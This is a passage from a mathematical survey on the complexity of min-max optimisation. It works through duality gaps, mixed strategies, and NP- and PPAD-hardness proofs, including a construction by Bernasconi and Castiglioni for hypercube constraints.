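because the opponent on the left has fewer choices. The left side is a convex problem, so standard methods can solve it. In the unit-square problem, the single reply y = 0 gives a bound of 0, but the two replies 0 and 1 give 1/4, which is exact. Maheshwari, Pimpalkhare and Chatterjee (2025), in *EXOTIC*, proved that the best list of n + 1 replies always gives the exact value when x has n variables, under mild conditions on f and the sets.

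An x that solves the problem for the best list need not minimise φ. For xy on the unit square, the list consisting of 0 twice gives the correct value, 0, but every x attains that value for this list, and only x = 0 minimises φ. We can check a proposed x by computing φ(x). If φ(x) equals the lower bound, x is globally optimal.

Finding the best list is itself hard because the list has n + 1 times as many variables as y. With ten variables per player, the search is over 110 variables. Maheshwari and colleagues use a tree search that divides the space into cells and searches mostly in the promising ones. The amount of computation it needs depends on how large the nearly optimal region is, and can be far less than a uniform grid needs. The method also applies to problems that are nonconvex in x but concave in y.

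### What mixed strategies change

The two-reply bound can also be read as a randomised strategy for the maximiser. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between y = 0 and y = 1 in the unit-square problem, the average payoff is

x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2 = (x − 1/2)² + 1/4.

The minimiser's best choice is x = 1/2, which gives 1/4. Since φ(1/2) is also 1/4, the maximiser cannot do better than the coin toss. So x = 1/2 and the coin toss form an equilibrium with a duality gap of zero.

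The same idea explains the non-stationary solution of 0.2xy − cos(y). If the maximiser picks −π or π with equal probability, the two slopes in x cancel and the average payoff is 1 for every x, so the minimiser has no reason to leave x = 0. GDA misses this solution because it tracks only one reply at a time.

In both problems f is convex in x, so the minimiser gains nothing by randomising. In other problems it can gain a lot. For sin(x + y), choosing x by a coin toss lowers the guaranteed value from 1 to 0. For a user who has to commit to a single x, the mixed value is therefore a lower bound on φ that may not be attainable.

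Allowing mixed strategies restores an equilibrium, but it is still not easy to find. The average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but there are infinitely many probabilities to choose. The finite lists of choices described earlier do not remove this difficulty, because Jin and colleagues find them by solving two larger min-max problems globally.

Another approach represents each player by a cloud of particles, each of which follows the gradient averaged over the opponent's cloud, with added random noise. The noise acts as a bonus for spreading out, so the method targets the equilibrium of a slightly altered game. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, 2026) proves that, in the limit of infinitely many particles, the players' distributions converge to this equilibrium exponentially fast if they start close enough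 to it. A finite cloud behaves similarly for a time exponential in the number of particles, up to a residual error. A counterexample by Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien shows that the method does not, in general, converge from every start, so its guarantee too is only local. For polynomial payoffs, *Semidefinite Programming for Min-Max Problems and Games* (2008) offers a global approach using convex relaxations like those used for certificates.

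### When a local solution is global

If f is convex in x, only the maximiser's side needs a global check. Suppose (a, b) is first-order stationary. Convexity means that a minimises f(x, b) over all allowed x. If b is also a global best reply to a, then for every x

φ(a) = f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b) ≤ φ(x),

so a is globally optimal and the pair is a saddle point.

The argument also works with tolerances. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that if x lies in a unit cube with d coordinates and the minimiser cannot gain ε by moving at most δ, then it cannot gain more than ε√d/δ by moving any distance. It follows that the excess of φ(a) over the lowest φ is at most

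[φ(a) − f(a, b)] + ε√d/δ.

With d = 100, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00001, the last term is 0.01. The bracketed expression measures how far b falls short of a best reply, and bounding it requires a certificate for φ(a).

Even without convexity in x, if (a, b) is a local minimax point and b is a global best reply to a, then a is a local minimum of φ. This is because φ(x) is never below the worst case over replies near b, and the two are equal at x = a. The point (a, b) can then fail to be a global solution only if φ is lower somewhere else.

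The existence condition of Jin and colleagues requires that every local maximum in y is global and that f is strongly concave around it. This rules out two of the three sources of the gap, because y cannot be at a local maximum that is not global, and the global solution cannot be non-stationary. However, x can still be at a local minimum of φ that is not global. For example, (x² − 1)² + 0.3x − y² meets the condition and has a local solution that is not global. If φ is also convex, every local minimax point is global.

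Unconstrained quadratic functions have this convexity whenever they have a local minimax point. At such a point, f cannot curve upwards in any direction of y. A quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere, so f is concave in y for every x, and Zhang and colleagues show that φ is convex too. With constraints, a local solution of a quadratic problem may not be global. For example, restricting y to between −1 and 1 in x² + xy + y² − y creates two separate peaks and a local saddle point that is not global. Without the restriction, φ would be infinite everywhere.

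A point can fail a local test and still be a global solution. Zhang and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = x³y on the whole plane, where (0, 1) is a global minimax point with zero gradient but is not a local minimax point. If x becomes slightly negative, f falls, and the maximiser can undo this only by moving y from 1 to 0 or below, which is too far for a local test to allow. In the global problem y can move any distance, so x = 0 minimises φ, which is infinite everywhere else.

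### Why no general test is fast

Global min-max optimisation is at least as hard as global minimisation. Any function g can be minimised by solving the min-max problem for f(x, y) = g(x) − y², whose global minimax points have y = 0 and x at a global minimum of g. If instead f(x, y) = g(y), evaluating φ at even one x requires maximising g globally.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a point within 1/24 of the global minimum of a smooth function on a cube is NP-hard. They also showed that an algorithm that uses only function values and gradients needs at least a constant times 2^d/d queries in the worst case, where d is the number of variables. For d = 100, that is about 10²⁸ queries, ignoring the constant.

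They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a problem has even an approximate saddle point. The proof turns a logical formula into a game. Each clause of the formula contains at most three variables, and each variable appears in at most three clauses. The minimiser chooses a number xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, which acts as the probability that the variable is true. Let P_j(x) be the probability that clause j fails. For the clause "A or B or not C", for example, it is (1 − x_A)(1 − x_B)x_C. The minimiser also chooses a number w_j for each clause, the maximiser chooses z_j, and the payoff is

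f = Σ P_j(x)(w_j − z_j)².

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the minimiser can use it to make every P_j zero. Then f is 0 whatever the other numbers are, and the pair is a saddle point.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, then for every x some clause has P_j above 1/24. Otherwise the Lovász local lemma would guarantee a satisfying assignment, because each clause shares variables with at most six others. On that clause, the players face a scaled copy of (x − y)² on the unit square, with w_j and z_j as the variables. If w_j and z_j are at least 1/4 apart, the minimiser gains at least P_j/16 by closing the distance. If they are closer, the maximiser gains at least that much by moving z_j to 0 or 1. One player can therefore always gain more than 1/384, so no approximate saddle point with that tolerance exists. A fast test for whether one exists would solve an NP-hard problem.

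Min-max problems are often harder than NP-complete ones. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check. In a min-max problem, a proposed x satisfies φ(x) ≤ c only if the objective is at most c for every y, so checking it requires a search over y. Deciding whether such an x exists is a problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is larger than NP.

Grüne and Wulf (2023), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*, showed that discrete min-max versions of many NP-complete problems are among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ. One example is deleting a limited number of vertices from a network to make its largest fully connected group as small as possible, which Rutenburg had already shown to be this hard in 1993. If Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP, no integer program of reasonable size can express these problems, so the standard solvers for NP-complete problems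 do not apply directly. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, proved that problems with polynomials on a box are equally hard when the second player has its own objective, a setting more general than min-max.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that even a first-order stationary point, which is a weaker requirement, is PPAD-hard to find, including over a hypercube.

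## What any algorithm can guarantee when the constraints are coupled

A first-order stationary point, unlike a saddle point, always exists if f is smooth and the allowed pairs form a closed, bounded, convex set. The remaining question is how long it takes to find one. Daskalakis and colleagues answered this in 2020 for coupled constraints, such as |x − y| ≤ 0.01, using a branch of complexity theory that deals with problems guaranteed to have a solution.

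### Search problems with a guaranteed solution

A search problem belongs to the class TFNP if every instance has a solution and a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, point out that such a problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP. If NP did equal co-NP, every unsatisfiable logical formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which few researchers believe.

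Researchers compare the difficulty of these problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two fast translations. One turns any instance of A into an instance of B, and the other turns any solution of that instance of B back into a solution of the original instance. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

The standard hard problem here is End-of-a-Line. Its instances are graphs in which every vertex has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. Vertex 1 has an arrow out but none in, and the task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends. Here is an instance with eight vertices:

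1 → 4 → 6 → 3

7 → 2 → 8

5

The solutions are vertices 3, 7 and 8. Vertex 5 is not a solution because it has no arrows. Every such graph has a solution, because vertex 1 is one end of a path and the other end of that path is a solution.

Following the arrows from vertex 1 reaches a solution in three steps. But a real instance consists of two short programs that compute the next and the previous vertex, rather than a list of arrows. If each vertex is a string of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ vertices, and the path from vertex 1 may pass through most of them. Nobody knows a method that is always much faster than following the path.

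The class PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to End-of-a-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-a-Line reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding approximate fixed points of continuous maps and finding Nash equilibria of general games are both PPAD-complete.

Local search problems always have a solution for a different reason. Each of finitely many candidates has a value, and a fast rule proposes a next candidate from the current one. The values cannot keep falling forever, so there is a candidate that the rule does not improve. Problems of this type form the class PLS.

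The class CLS, for "continuous local search", has both features. An instance consists of a continuous step rule g and a continuous quantity p, and the task is to find a point x where the step lowers p by at most ε. Gradient descent fits this description, with the objective function as p. Fearnley and colleagues proved that CLS is the intersection of PPAD and PLS. They also proved that finding a stationary point of a single smooth function is one of the hardest problems in CLS, even on the unit square, if the required precision is exponentially fine.

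### Hard to compute and hard to query

In the white-box model, an algorithm receives the code that computes f and its gradient, and may analyse it in any way. Hardness results in this model are conditional, because PPAD-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if PPAD contains problems that no such algorithm solves, which nobody has proved. Cryptography provides some evidence that PPAD does contain such problems. Hubáček and Yogev showed that CLS, and therefore PPAD, contains hard problems if programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from.

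In the black-box model, an algorithm can access f only by querying its value and gradient at pairs it chooses. GDA, extragradient and optimistic GDA all work this way. A query lower bound gives the minimum number of queries needed, so it relies on no unproved assumption and holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power between queries.

A problem can require few queries but a lot of computation. If f is a quadratic function of 200 variables, 201 well-chosen gradient queries are enough to determine its gradient everywhere, but computing a stationary point from the resulting formula may still take a very long time. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) mentions another example, a method for finding fixed points of contraction maps that makes few queries but takes a long time to run.

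### How far each player may move

An approximate local min-max equilibrium is a pair from which neither player can gain ε by unilaterally moving a distance of at most δ. Daskalakis and colleagues divide the values of δ into three ranges based on the Lipschitz constant G and the smoothness constant L.

- In the trivial regime, δ is below ε/G. A move of length δ changes f by at most Gδ, which is less than ε, so every allowed pair is an equilibrium.
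- In the local regime, δ is below √(2ε/L). An equilibrium always exists, but not every pair is one.
- In the global regime, δ is comparable to the diameter of the set of allowed pairs. An equilibrium may not exist, and it is NP-hard to decide whether one does.

For (x − y)² on the unit square, G = 2√2 and L = 4. With ε = 0.01, the trivial regime ends at δ = 0.0035 and the local regime at δ = 0.071.

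| δ | Which pairs are equilibria when ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | All of them |
| 0.05 | Every pair with x and y less than 0.075 apart, and a few others near the corners |
| 0.2 | A few pairs near the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), such as (0.09, 0) |
| 0.25 or more | None |

At δ = 0.2, a pair with x = y no longer qualifies, because the maximiser can gain 0.04 by moving away. The pair (0.09, 0) still qualifies, because the minimiser can gain only 0.0081 by moving to 0, and the maximiser only 0.004 by moving to 0.2. The local regime's bound is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a solution to exist.

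A claim to have found an approximate equilibrium means little without these constants, because any pair is an approximate equilibrium if δ is below ε/G.

### Why a solution exists in the local regime

Let K be the set of allowed pairs, and let M be one step of GDA with step size 1, followed by projection of the whole pair onto K:

M(x, y) = the pair in K nearest to (x − f_x, y + f_y).

If two pairs are a distance r apart, they are at most (1 + L)r apart after the gradient step, because their gradients differ by at most Lr. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points. M is therefore a continuous map from K to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point (a, b).

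At the fixed point, the projection exactly undoes the gradient step. This happens only if the step does not point even partly towards any other allowed pair, which means that

−f_x(a, b)·(x − a) + f_y(a, b)·(y − b) ≤ 0 for every (x, y) in K.

Setting y = b leaves f_x(a, b)·(x − a) ≥ 0 whenever (x, b) is feasible, so the minimiser cannot improve to first order. Setting x = a shows the same for the maximiser. So (a, b) is a first-order stationary point, and in the local regime every such point is an approximate equilibrium.

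This argument turns the search for an equilibrium into the search for a fixed point of M, so it also places the problem in PPAD. Daskalakis and colleagues worked out how nearly fixed a point must be to count as an equilibrium. For (x − y)² with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a pair is an equilibrium if a projected GDA step of size 1 moves it by less than 0.0017.

Such a one-step test is useful because, as *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* notes, checking whether an arbitrary candidate satisfies the definition of an equilibrium is co-NP-hard in general. A pair can satisfy the definition and still fail the one-step test at the tolerance needed to prove that it does. For this reason, later papers state their results for approximate fixed points of GDA.

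### The 2020 theorem

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local min-max equilibrium in the local regime is PPAD-complete when the constraints are coupled linear inequalities. The problem remains hard even when G, L, 1/ε and 1/δ grow only polynomially with the number of variables. So unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no algorithm can be guaranteed to find such an equilibrium in time polynomial in all of these quantities.

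Hard instances need either many variables or very fine precision. The problem is PPAD-complete even with two variables per player, but only at exponentially fine precision. At ordinary precision, a user with so few variables can search a grid. With a spacing of 0.01, the grid has about 10⁸ points in four dimensions, which is manageable, but about 10²⁰⁰ in 100 dimensions.

The proof encodes a map from a d-dimensional cube to itself. At each point of a grid, it records a sign for each coordinate, showing whether the map raises or lowers it. The function f blends these signs smoothly, so both players' gradients follow them. Stationary points of f can then occur only in grid cells where the map raises each coordinate at some corners and lowers it at others, and the map barely moves the points in those cells.

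The same construction gives a query bound. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that finding an approximate fixed point takes at least 2^d evaluations of the map in the worst case. Each query to f and its gradient requires evaluating the map at only d + 1 grid points, so any algorithm for the min-max problem needs at least 2^d/(d + 1) queries in the worst case. With 50 variables per player, that is about 2 × 10¹³ queries.

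### The proof in one dimension

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* replaced the grid and the blending with a short formula. It starts from a variational inequality. Given a function F that assigns a vector to each point of a set Q, the task is to find a point z in Q such that

F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every z′ in Q.

If a particle always moves in the direction −F(z), the solutions are the points where it stays put, either because F(z) is zero or because the boundary of Q blocks it. If F is the gradient of some function, the solutions are that function's stationary points for minimisation. Otherwise, there is no function for the particle to descend.

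The paper proved that this problem is PPAD-complete even for linear functions F(z) = Dz + c on the unit cube, with a tolerance that does not shrink as the dimension grows. The proof reduces from the problem of finding Nash equilibria of polymatrix games, in which each player plays two-player games against its neighbours in a network.

To turn a variational inequality into a min-max problem, let both players choose points in the cube and set

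f(x, y) = F(x)·(x − y),

with the coupled constraint that no coordinate of x differs from the same coordinate of y by more than a small Δ. In one dimension, f(x, y) = (Dx + c)(x − y), and the slopes are

f_x = (Dx + c) + D(x − y)

f_y = −(Dx + c).

The minimiser moves in the direction −f_x and the maximiser in the direction f_y. Both therefore move in the direction −F(x), as the particle does, apart from a leftover term D(x − y), which the constraint keeps below |D|Δ in size.

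Suppose F(x) is larger than |D|Δ. Both players then want to lower their variables. The coupled constraint can stop only the player whose variable is smaller, so the other player can still move unless both variables are at 0. In that case x = 0 solves the variational inequality, because F(0) is positive and no feasible point lies below 0. The same reasoning applies at 1 when F(x) is less than −|D|Δ. At every other stationary point, F(x) is within |D|Δ of zero, so x is an approximate solution.

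For example, let F(x) = 0.3 − x and Δ = 0.01. The variational inequality has solutions 0, 0.3 and 1. The stationary points of the min-max problem are (0, 0) and (1, 1), along with some pairs close to (0.3, 0.3), each with x between 0.29 and 0.31.

Without the coupled constraint, there are two more stationary points, (0.15, 0) and (0.65, 1). Neither value of x is close to a solution of the variational inequality. At (0.15, 0), F(x) is 0.15 and the leftover term is −0.15, so they cancel and the minimiser stops. The maximiser stays at 0 because its gradient is negative there and it cannot go below 0.

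With more variables, the leftover term becomes Dᵀ(x − y), where Dᵀ is the transpose of D. The argument still works one coordinate at a time, because both the cube and the coupled constraint restrict each coordinate separately.

The simpler formula f(x, y) = x·F(y) does not work with this constraint. The minimiser's slope is F(y), which is close to F(x), as required. But the maximiser's slope is Dᵀx, which may point in a different direction, so the maximiser need not move when the constraint blocks the minimiser. This f is also linear in each player's variable, and such problems are easy to solve whenever the allowed pairs form a convex set.

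The simpler formula does work if the two players face different constraints. If the maximiser must choose y = x while the minimiser may move freely, the minimiser's slope is F(x) and the maximiser has no choice to make. The paper used this to show that constraints alone can make a convex-concave problem PPAD-hard. It calls such constraints "independent", although the minimiser's x determines y.

The new proof also strengthens the theorem. The hard functions are now quadratic in x and linear in y, and L stays fixed as the dimension grows. The 2020 proof required δ to exceed the trivial threshold ε/G by a factor of order d³⁰, while the new one requires only a factor of order √d. For d = 100, these factors are 10⁶⁰ and 10, ignoring constants.

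The query bound still depends on the older construction. The new functions are quadratic, so a few gradient queries reveal D and c, and the only remaining difficulty is computational.

### Why minimisation is easier

Projected gradient descent finds a stationary point of a single function in a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², regardless of the dimension. Bernasconi and colleagues note that some polynomial dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. Each extra decimal digit of precision multiplies the limit on steps by 100, so in the earlier example of gradient descent the limit rises from 2,000 steps for one digit to about 10⁶¹ for 30. Minimisation can therefore be CLS-hard at exponentially fine precision and still be practical at ordinary precision, but min-max problems with coupled constraints are already hard at ordinary precision.

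The proof fails if both players minimise. For both slopes to match F(x), the function would have to be F(x)·(x + y). In one dimension, the slope in x would then have a leftover term D(x + y), where D is the derivative of F, and keeping x close to y does not make this term small. With F(x) = 0.3 − x, the pair (0.3, 0.3) should be stationary because F(0.3) = 0, but the leftover term there is −0.6.

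Daskalakis and colleagues explain the underlying difference by comparing long paths on a grid, where each step changes one player's variable and improves the value for that player. Suppose every step changes f by 1. If both players minimise, f falls by 1 at every step, so the path can never return to its start and its length cannot exceed the range of f.

This also makes it hard to encode an End-of-a-Line problem in such a function. To assign a value to a point on the path, the designer would have to know how many steps lead to it, which may require following the path from its start.

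If one player minimises and the other maximises, their steps can alternate, and f can go 1, 0, 1, 0 along a path of any length. The designer can then fill in each value by looking only at the neighbouring steps. The path can even close, as this example shows:

| Pair | f | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | The minimiser changes x to 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | The maximiser changes y to 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | The minimiser changes x to 0 |
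| (0, 1) | 0 | The maximiser changes y to 0 |

Finding another easily computed quantity that falls along the way, in place of f, probably would not place this min-max problem in CLS. If it did, every problem in PPAD would also belong to PLS, and according to Fearnley and colleagues, researchers believe that neither class contains the other.

### How much depends on the coupling

The hardness in these results comes from the coupling between the constraints, which is a serious objection to using them to explain why min-max problems are hard in practice. In both the 2020 proof and its simplification, f is linear (and therefore concave) in y, and x is constrained to stay close to y. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that, when the constraints on x and y are independent, known algorithms find stationary points of such functions with a number of queries polynomial in d and 1/ε.

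In the one-dimensional example, an algorithm may stop at (0.15, 0) or (0.65, 1) once the coupled constraint is gone. These are valid stationary points of the min-max problem, but they do not solve the variational inequality, so the reduction no longer works.

Most of the applications that motivated the research have no such coupling. In adversarial training, the limit on how far an attacker may alter an image does not depend on the network's weights. In a GAN, neither network's weights restrict the other's. The 2020 theorem does apply to problems where the players share a resource, such as a network link whose total capacity limits both. It left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for the more common case of product constraints. In 2026, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* and Bernasconi and colleagues proved hardness for that case in the white-box and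 black-box models.

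## Why independent constraints do not make the problem easy

The simplest product constraints form a hypercube, where every variable lies between 0 and 1 whatever the other player does. In February 2026, Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding a first-order stationary point is PPAD-hard even on the hypercube. Daskalakis and colleagues had already shown that the problem belongs to PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. It remains hard when 1/ε, the Lipschitz constant G, the smoothness constant L and the range of f all grow only polynomially with d, the number of variables per player, so the hardness does not depend on extreme precision or very steep functions.

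### Why a payoff cannot force imitation

Many proofs that Nash equilibria are hard to find rely on imitation. They start from a map F whose fixed points are hard to find. One player chooses y to be close to x, and the other chooses x to be close to F(y). At an equilibrium, y = x and x = F(y), so x is a fixed point of F.

This needs two players with different but compatible aims. In a min-max problem, one player's gain is the other's loss, so any term that rewards one player for bringing x and y closer rewards the other for moving them apart. The proofs for coupled constraints avoided this difficulty by using the constraint to keep x close to y.

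A penalty in the payoff cannot replace that constraint. Suppose we add 100(x − y)² to the earlier example f(x, y) = (0.3 − x)(x − y), where the variational inequality has the solutions 0, 0.3 and 1. At (0.8, 0.7975) the players are close together, and the penalty contributes 200(x − y) = 0.5 to the slope in x, which cancels F(0.8) = −0.5. Neither player's slope exceeds 0.0025 in size, so the pair counts as stationary at a tolerance of 0.01, although 0.8 is 0.2 away from the nearest solution.

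Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore stopped trying to keep the players close together everywhere. Instead, they combined two hard problems. A stationary point solves the first if the players are close together where they should be far apart, and the second otherwise.

### PureCircuit and LinVI

One of the two problems is PureCircuit, which Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, introduced as a starting point for hardness proofs. An instance is a network of nodes and logic gates that may contain loops. The task is to give every node the value 0, 1 or ⊥ so that every gate is satisfied. The symbol ⊥ stands for any number strictly between 0 and 1 and carries no information. Each node is the output of exactly one gate, and two types of gate are enough:

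| Gate | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| NOR (two inputs, one output) | Both 0 | 1 |
| | At least one 1 | 0 |
| | Anything else | No requirement |
| PURIFY (one input, two outputs) | 0 | Both 0 |
| | 1 | Both 1 |
| | ⊥ | At least one output is 0 or 1 |

Here is a small instance with five nodes:

- PURIFY takes node 1 and outputs nodes 2 and 3.
- NOR takes nodes 2 and 3 and outputs node 4.
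- PURIFY takes node 4 and outputs nodes 1 and 5.

If node 1 were 0, nodes 2 and 3 would be 0, node 4 would be 1, and node 1 would have to be 1. If node 1 were 1, the same loop would force it to be 0. Node 1 must therefore be ⊥. One solution sets nodes 1, 3 and 4 to ⊥, node 2 to 0 and node 5 to 1.

Without PURIFY gates, setting every node to ⊥ would solve any instance. The NOR gate must also output 0 whenever one input is 1, even if the other is ⊥. Deligkas and colleagues showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time without this requirement. A solution always exists because the gates can be written as a continuous map from a cube to itself, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

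To prove that PureCircuit is PPAD-complete, Deligkas and colleagues built a circuit that locates an approximate fixed point on a grid. Some of its nodes hold a grid point, and trees of PURIFY gates make many copies of this point, nearly all free of ⊥. For each copy, the circuit computes whether a given map raises or lowers each coordinate and feeds the answers back to the nodes that hold the grid point. If the answer for some coordinate were "raise" at every copy free of ⊥, the feedback would set that coordinate to its maximum, where the map can only lower it. Both answers must therefore occur for every coordinate. The copies free of ⊥ are at most one grid step apart, so they lie close to an approximate fixed point.

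The other problem, LinVI, is the linear variational inequality from the previous section, which is PPAD-complete even at some constant tolerance ρ > 0. Given an m × m matrix D and a vector c, both with entries between −1 and 1, the task is to find a point z in the unit cube such that

(Dz + c)ⱼ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ −ρ

for every coordinate j and every z′ⱼ between 0 and 1. Checking a proposed z is easy, because it is enough to try z′ⱼ = 0 and z′ⱼ = 1 for each j.

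### Storing a bit in the distance between the players

In Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction, each node v of the circuit has a block of variables xᵛ for the minimiser and an equally long block yᵛ for the maximiser. (Their paper makes x the maximiser. The signs here are reversed to match the earlier sections.) The node's value is 0 if the squared distance ‖xᵛ − yᵛ‖² is at most 3m, 1 if it is at least 3m + 1, and ⊥ in between. A smooth function converts the squared distance into a number b_v between 0 and 1.

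Each node also has a target s_v, which is the value its gate should output. For a NOR gate with inputs u and v, the target is 1 when b_u + b_v is at most 1/4, and 0 when the sum is at least 1/2. For a PURIFY gate, let ℓ be a smooth function that is 0 up to 5/12 and 1 from 7/12 onwards. For an input value b, the two targets are ℓ(b + 1/4) and ℓ(b − 1/4). For example, b = 0.5 gives ℓ(0.75) = 1 and ℓ(0.25) = 0. The two arguments differ by 1/2, and ℓ lies strictly between 0 and 1 only on an interval of width 1/6, so at least one target is always exactly 0 or 1.

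The payoff has to make the distances agree with the targets. A first attempt is to add up s_v H_v over all nodes, where the "linking function" H_v depends only on xᵛ and yᵛ. Suppose each block has a single variable and H_v = xᵛ + yᵛ. If the target is 1, the minimiser chooses xᵛ = 0 and the maximiser chooses yᵛ = 1, so the two variables are as far apart as possible. If the target is 0, this term disappears.

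Later gates disturb this arrangement. Suppose node v is an input to a NOR gate with output w, and H_w is currently 5, so the payoff contains the term 5s_w. The minimiser can reduce s_w from 1 to 0 by moving xᵛ away from yᵛ, which turns node v into a 1, even if v's own gate requires a 0. The maximiser has the opposite incentive.

The targets depend on xᵛ and yᵛ only through their squared distance, so the disturbance adds 2Δ_v(xᵛ − yᵛ) to the minimiser's gradient and subtracts the same amount from the maximiser's. Here Δ_v is a sum over the gate outputs w that depend on v. Each term is H_w multiplied by the rate at which s_w changes with the squared distance at v.

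### Cancelling the disturbance with many guesses

If Δ_v were known in advance, adding −Δ_v‖xᵛ − yᵛ‖² to the payoff would cancel the disturbance. But Δ_v depends on the stationary point that the algorithm has yet to find. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore give each node n copies of its variables, with a different guess Mᵢ at the correction for each copy. The full payoff is

f(x, y) = Σ_v s_v H_v + Σ_v Σᵢ Mᵢ ‖xᵢᵛ − yᵢᵛ‖².

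The guesses form a grid with spacing δ that runs from about −δn/2 to δn/2. In copy i, the remaining disturbance is Mᵢ + Δ_v, so the guess is good if this sum is close to 0.

Adding copies widens the grid, but it may also increase Δ_v, because each H_w then contains more variables. With H_v = xᵛ + yᵛ summed over the copies, the disturbance could grow as fast as the grid. The construction needs a linking function that is small whenever the players are close, and it uses the function from the coupled proofs, ⟨F(x), x − y⟩, with the matrix and vector of a LinVI instance:

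H_v = Σᵢ (Dxᵢᵛ + c)·(xᵢᵛ − yᵢᵛ).

In a copy with a bad guess, the minimiser gains by moving towards the maximiser's position if Mᵢ + Δ_v is large and positive, and the maximiser gains by moving towards the minimiser's if it is large and negative. In both cases the pair can be stationary only if the players are already close, with a distance in each coordinate of at most 3m/|Mᵢ + Δ_v| plus a small term that depends on ε.

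Since the guesses are evenly spaced, these bounds add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that grows only logarithmically. For example, if δ = 1 and Δ_v = 0, and we leave out the copy whose guess is exactly right, the values of 1/|Mᵢ + Δ_v| add up to about 14 for a thousand copies. For a million copies, they add up to about 27, while the grid's range grows from ±500 to ±500,000.

The same logarithmic bound holds wherever Δ_v lies, so the argument is not circular. The bound limits the total distance between the players at each node, which limits every H_w and therefore every Δ_v. If n is large enough, Δ_v falls well inside the grid, and at least 1/δ copies of each node have a remaining disturbance of at most 1.

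### A satisfied circuit or a LinVI solution

Suppose an algorithm has found a stationary point, and consider a node whose target is 0. The linking function drops out, so xᵢᵛ and yᵢᵛ are almost equal in every copy whose remaining disturbance is at least δ. At most two copies have a smaller disturbance. Each has m variables between 0 and 1, so together they contribute at most 2m to the squared distance. The other copies together contribute at most m, so the total is at most 3m and the node's value is 0, as the gate requires.

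If the target is 1, the outcome depends on the copies with good guesses. If the distances between xᵢᵛ and yᵢᵛ in one of these copies add up to less than ρ/10 over the m coordinates, all the unwanted terms in the minimiser's gradient are small, and xᵢᵛ solves LinVI. The penalty of 100(x − y)² failed in this case because its coefficient was so large that even a tiny distance could cancel F.

If there is no such copy, each copy with good guesses adds at least ρ²/(100m) to the squared distance. There are at least 1/δ of them, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni set δ = ρ²/(1024m²), so the total is more than 10m. This exceeds 3m + 1, so the node's value is 1.

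Any smooth H_v that is zero whenever xᵛ = yᵛ has a stationary point where the players are close, again by Brouwer's theorem, so a different linking function could not have ruled these points out. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead made them hard to find. Stationary points where the players are far apart, such as (0.15, 0) and (0.65, 1) in the earlier example, broke the reduction for coupled constraints. They cause no problem here because a large distance represents a 1.

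Given a stationary point, one first tests whether any xᵢᵛ solves LinVI. If none does, the distances give values that satisfy every gate of the circuit. The LinVI instance and the circuit both come from the same End-of-a-Line problem, so a solution to either one solves that problem. Finding a stationary point is therefore PPAD-hard.

The construction is very large. Even if ρ were as large as 1, a LinVI instance with 10 variables and a circuit with 10 nodes would lead to more than 10³⁷ variables per player and a tolerance below 10⁻⁷⁴. These sizes grow only polynomially with the original instance, which is enough for a PPAD-hardness proof, but they don't show at what size practical problems become hard.

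### From hard to compute to hard to query

The February theorem does not rule out a method that uses few queries but has a very long running time. Such a method exists for contraction maps, which multiply the distance between any two points by at most 1 − γ. *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2024) shows how to find an approximate fixed point in k variables with a number of queries proportional to k² log(1/ε).

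*A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) describes a later version that needs about k log(1/(εγ)) queries. Each query either finds an approximate fixed point or rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. The paper bounds the running time by k log(1/(εγ)) raised to a power proportional to k. For k = 50 and εγ = 10⁻⁶, these bounds are about a thousand queries and 10¹⁵⁰ steps of computation, ignoring constants.

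The instances in the February proof may allow a similar shortcut. A PureCircuit instance is an explicit list of gates, so an algorithm that has the list needs no queries. As in the coupled case, a few queries also reveal D and c. A query bound can be proved only if part of the problem is hidden from the algorithm.

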